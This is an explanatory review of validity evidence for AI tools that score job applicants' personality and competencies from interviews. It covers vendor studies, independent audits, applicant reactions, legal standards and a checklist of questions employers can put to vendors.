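In *Validity evidence for personality scores from algorithms trained on low-stakes verbal data*, Stevenor, Hickman and colleagues (2024) took models trained on students' mock interviews, where little is at stake, and applied them to real interviews. The models used only the candidates' words.

Stevenor and colleagues found that, among 107 applicants, the software's scores were closer to interviewers' ratings than to the applicants' self-reports or their references' ratings. The references are the most informative comparison because they knew the applicants but had not judged the interviews. Scores that measured the traits themselves should have agreed well with the references' ratings too, though references chosen by an applicant may be generous. The number of words an applicant spoke correlated strongly with every score except emotional stability. None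 of the four sources (software, interviewers, applicants and references) distinguished the traits well from one another.

The researchers later obtained supervisors' ratings of job performance for 25 people. The correlations between these ratings and the software's scores were weak to moderate and not statistically significant. With so few people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant, and an observed correlation of 0.20 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from -0.21 to 0.55. The result is therefore not evidence for or against the software.

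### General-purpose tools

An employer can also buy a tool built for another purpose and run interview transcripts through it. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2019), in *Validity Evidence for Off-the-Shelf Language-Based Personality Assessment Using Video Interviews*, tested this with Personality Insights, which IBM had trained on the tweets and self-reports of Twitter users. On 166 video interviews, the tool's scores correlated with self-reports at 0.18 for openness, 0.17 for agreeableness, 0.06 for extraversion and 0.05 for conscientiousness, all well below the average of 0.33 that IBM reported for social media text.

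The tool's neuroticism scores correlated at -0.20 with self-reports and -0.41 with observers' ratings, so it tended to give lower scores to people who seemed more anxious. Its neuroticism scores also correlated at 0.70 with its conscientiousness scores, although anxious people usually describe themselves as less conscientious. A reversed neuroticism scale would produce this pattern, but the study did not establish the cause. An employer who selected for low neuroticism scores would have tended to favor more anxious candidates. IBM withdrew the tool in 2021.

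Large language models do better than this, at least on some traits. Zhang and colleagues had 685 people record interview answers for a fictitious management traineeship. Four of the eight questions concerned extraversion, and the other four concerned conscientiousness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated both traits from the transcripts without any training examples. For comparison, the researchers trained a smaller model on the same interviews.

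| Label | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, observers | 40% | 53% | 36% |
| Conscientiousness, observers | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| Extraversion, self-report | 10% | 18% | 9% |
| Conscientiousness, self-report | below 0 | below 0 | 3% |

The percentages are R² values, so GPT-4's 53% implies a correlation of at least 0.73 with observers' ratings of extraversion. The GPT models hadn't learned from either set of labels, so training on observers' ratings can't explain why they agree more closely with observers. This supports the explanation that people and software judging the same interview tend to reach similar conclusions.

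The professional recruiters' ratings are more relevant to a hiring decision. Two recruiters scored each candidate on four job-related skills and on the interview as a whole, and both GPT models' predictions had an R² below zero for all five scores. A negative R² does not rule out some ability to rank people, and the recruiters agreed only moderately with each other. Still, the researchers concluded that the models were unsuitable for selecting candidates. They also had 145 participants repeat the interview 7 to 24 months later and found that the models' reliability was far below what experts recommend for hiring. The GPT models and the trained model reproduced human observers' biases and sometimes enlarged them.

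These GPT models are now old, and newer ones may score transcripts better. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews* introduces a more suitable dataset for testing them, with 3,876 mock interview recordings from 646 people. The dataset was made for a 2025 competition because earlier contests had relied mostly on social media videos.

But a better model can't find evidence that the applicant never gave. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) tested this in a simulation of an assessment centre, where employers watch candidates do exercises that resemble work. The 363 participants held brief online group discussions. Software transcribed the recordings and separated the speakers, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each person. Its scores correlated with personality and intelligence tests at 0.20 for openness and intelligence, 0.12 to 0.16 for extraversion,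 agreeableness and narcissism, and 0.07 to 0.11 for emotional stability and conscientiousness. The conscientiousness result was no better than chance.

Trained people who read a sample of the same transcripts did slightly worse than Gemini on most traits, so the short discussions probably revealed little about personality. Averages of several Gemini runs were highly reliable (0.75 to 0.92), but only for the same transcript. The researchers judged the scores insufficient for selection on their own, partly because the scores could disadvantage one gender, but thought they might be useful as a very cheap addition to other evidence.

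### HireVue's evidence on job skills

The best published evidence that automated interviews predict job performance comes from a vendor and concerns competency scores, not personality scores. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) describes 15 models that score competencies such as adaptability, problem solving and teamwork. Four of its five authors worked for HireVue, which sells such assessments, and the fifth was at Utah State University.

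A competency is a cluster of knowledge, skills and other attributes that someone applies at work. It describes how well they handle a particular kind of task, whereas a trait describes what they tend to do. The two can overlap. The researchers consider their "dependability" competency similar to conscientiousness, but treat problem solving as distinct from personality. A competency is easier to judge from an interview, because an answer to "tell me about a time you adapted to a change" is a sample of the relevant behaviour, or at least the applicant's account of it.

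HireVue's team trained the models on real applicants' answers. They hired 30 people to rate the answers, with at least two rating each one, and gave them written examples of weak, middling and strong responses. The models received only the words, not the applicant's voice or face. Their scores correlated at 0.66 on average with the human ratings. When applicants took a second interview, about six weeks later on average, the models' scores for the two interviews correlated at 0.72.

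The competencies were hard to tell apart. Their scores correlated at 0.58 on average, and communication correlated at 0.74 with the others. Someone who explains herself clearly tends to score well on all of them, as in Hickman's study.

In five organisations with 1,124 workers in total, the software's average interview score correlated with job performance at 0.20 to 0.27, with a weighted average of 0.24. Performance measures included supervisors' ratings and customer satisfaction surveys. These figures are not corrected for error or range restriction, so the fair comparison is with the uncorrected average of 0.32 for structured interviews scored by people. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people the software scored in the top half would also perform in the top half, compared with about 60 of every 100 for human interviewers. An employer with 25,000 applicants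 might accept that difference to save thousands of hours of work.

This evidence is respectable but has gaps. Nobody rated the same workers' interviews by hand, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted their performance better. It covers only five organisations, and outsiders can't check the questions or recordings because they are proprietary. Liff and colleagues also write that the personality scores in Hickman and colleagues' study predicted university grades, but that study found no significant correlation.

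The researchers trained the model with a penalty for score differences between demographic groups. Average scores differed between groups by at most 0.14 standard deviations in the training data and by at most 0.20 in four of the organisations. But for the training data, the team had to guess applicants' gender, ethnicity and age from video stills, using software that was right about ethnicity 87% of the time. Such mistakes mix the groups together and make any gap look smaller. Similar averages also don't rule out measurement bias.

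HireVue can cite this study in support of its competency scores, but a vendor of Big Five scores can't, even if its product uses the same kind of interview and software.

### Audits of commercial products

Outsiders can test a product without knowing how it works by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the score changes. In 2022, Alene Rhea and colleagues did this with Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from résumés and online profiles. Crystal often gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as plain text, although the file format adds no evidence about the person. Scores also changed with the source of the text, for example between a person's résumé and their LinkedIn profile, which is easier to defend because the two may contain different evidence.

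The auditors also found that Humantic AI persistently, and often incorrectly, linked résumés to online profiles, so material from one source could affect a score supposedly based on another. They concluded that neither product was stable enough to count as a valid test.

In 2021, journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, tested Retorio, a German product that estimated the Big Five from short videos. An actress's scores changed when she gave the same answers wearing glasses or a headscarf. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video also changed the results. The company replied that such things influence human interviewers too. That is true, but it is a poor defence of a product that employers use to assess traits such as conscientiousness.

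These products may have changed since, so the audits do not show how the current versions perform. Public evidence on them is uneven. HireVue has published the competency study, and the chatbot company Juji took part in Fan's research, but Hickman and colleagues observed that vendors generally released little beyond comparisons of group averages. They also describe large differences between vendors. Some fix the interview questions, some let clients write them, and some retrain the model for each job. Evidence for one of these arrangements does not apply to the others. A product also needs new evidence when its vendor replaces the language model, because it is then in effect a new test.

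### How applicants react to being scored by AI

Applicants behave differently when they know software will judge them. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes how Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers. Participants who expected an AI evaluator admitted to considerably more exaggeration and deceptive embellishment than those who expected a person, and an analysis of their videos confirmed the difference. Many defended their behavior as necessary in an unpredictable situation.

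The AI product in the study gave people who embellished their qualifications the same scores as people who truthfully claimed the same ones. Human evaluators generally marked the embellishers down and gave their highest ratings to people who seemed authentic. An employer who switches from human evaluators to software may therefore encourage exaggeration and lose the ability to notice it.

This also weakens the case for using interview scores to get around faked questionnaires. Most of the models described here learned from volunteers or from interviews that people rated. If applicants talk longer and claim more when they expect a machine to assess them, a model that gives long answers higher scores will raise those applicants' scores.

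The researchers found that explaining the assessment remedied the problem. They told one group that the software would analyze their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and rate their teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality. That group behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator. Companies often keep such details secret for fear that applicants will game the system, but in this experiment secrecy made the problem worse.

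### What professional standards and the law require

Professional standards are usually stricter than the law. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* and SIOP's *Principles* call for validity evidence for each intended use of a test, and again after a major change such as new questions. Under the *Principles*, an employer should also analyse the job first. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires an employer to show that a selection method is job-related and necessary for the business if it disproportionately excludes a protected group. The federal Uniform Guidelines of 1978 describe the studies that can show this. An executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for federal agencies but did not change the statute. Disability law also matters, because a disability can affect someone's speech or expression. Some places add their own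 rules. Illinois requires notice and consent for AI analysis of video interviews, and New York City requires a yearly bias audit, which does not examine whether the scores predict performance. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk and requires developers to manage risks, examine their data for bias, state the system's accuracy and allow for human oversight. It does not specifically require a study of job performance. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers should check which date applies. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions from faces or voices in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

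### What an employer should ask for

An employer can ask a vendor for the following, in this order. A poor answer to any of the first three requests is usually enough reason to stop.

1. **The label, and the reason this job needs the trait.** The vendor should say whether the software learned from self-reports, from ratings by people who watched the recordings, or from records of performance. Without this, nobody knows what the score refers to. Without an analysis of the job, even an accurate score may be irrelevant.

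2. **A study of job performance.** It should cover real applicants in similar jobs, report the uncorrected correlation and the number of people, and use the same score that the employer will see. If the vendor has no such study, the employer does not know whether choosing people with high scores will produce better workers. Agreement with a questionnaire or with interviewers can't fill this gap.

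3. **Results for new people answering new questions.** The vendor should report a correlation, along with the error of a method that gives everyone the average score. If the only test used familiar speakers or the original questions, the product may fail on the employer's own interviews.

4. **Scores from a second interview.** Scoring the same recording twice is not enough. The vendor should also show what happens when only the file format, camera, lighting or background changes. Otherwise an applicant may have lost the job because of a bad day or a bookshelf.

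5. **Correlations among the scores, and between each score and the number of words spoken.** If these are missing, a profile with five traits may be one judgement about fluency, printed five times.

6. **Accuracy for different groups.** Average scores by gender, ethnicity and age are a start, but the vendor should also compare people from different groups who perform equally well at work, and explain how applicants with disabilities can take part. Without this, the employer can't tell whether the software makes larger or more harmful mistakes about some groups than others.

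7. **The gain over what the employer already does.** The vendor should compare the product with a structured interview scored by people, or with a work-related questionnaire, for the same applicants. A score can predict performance and still add nothing to a method the employer already uses.

Few vendors will have all seven. An employer that hires hundreds of people a year can supply the second item itself by recording the scores, hiring without using them, and comparing them with performance a year later.
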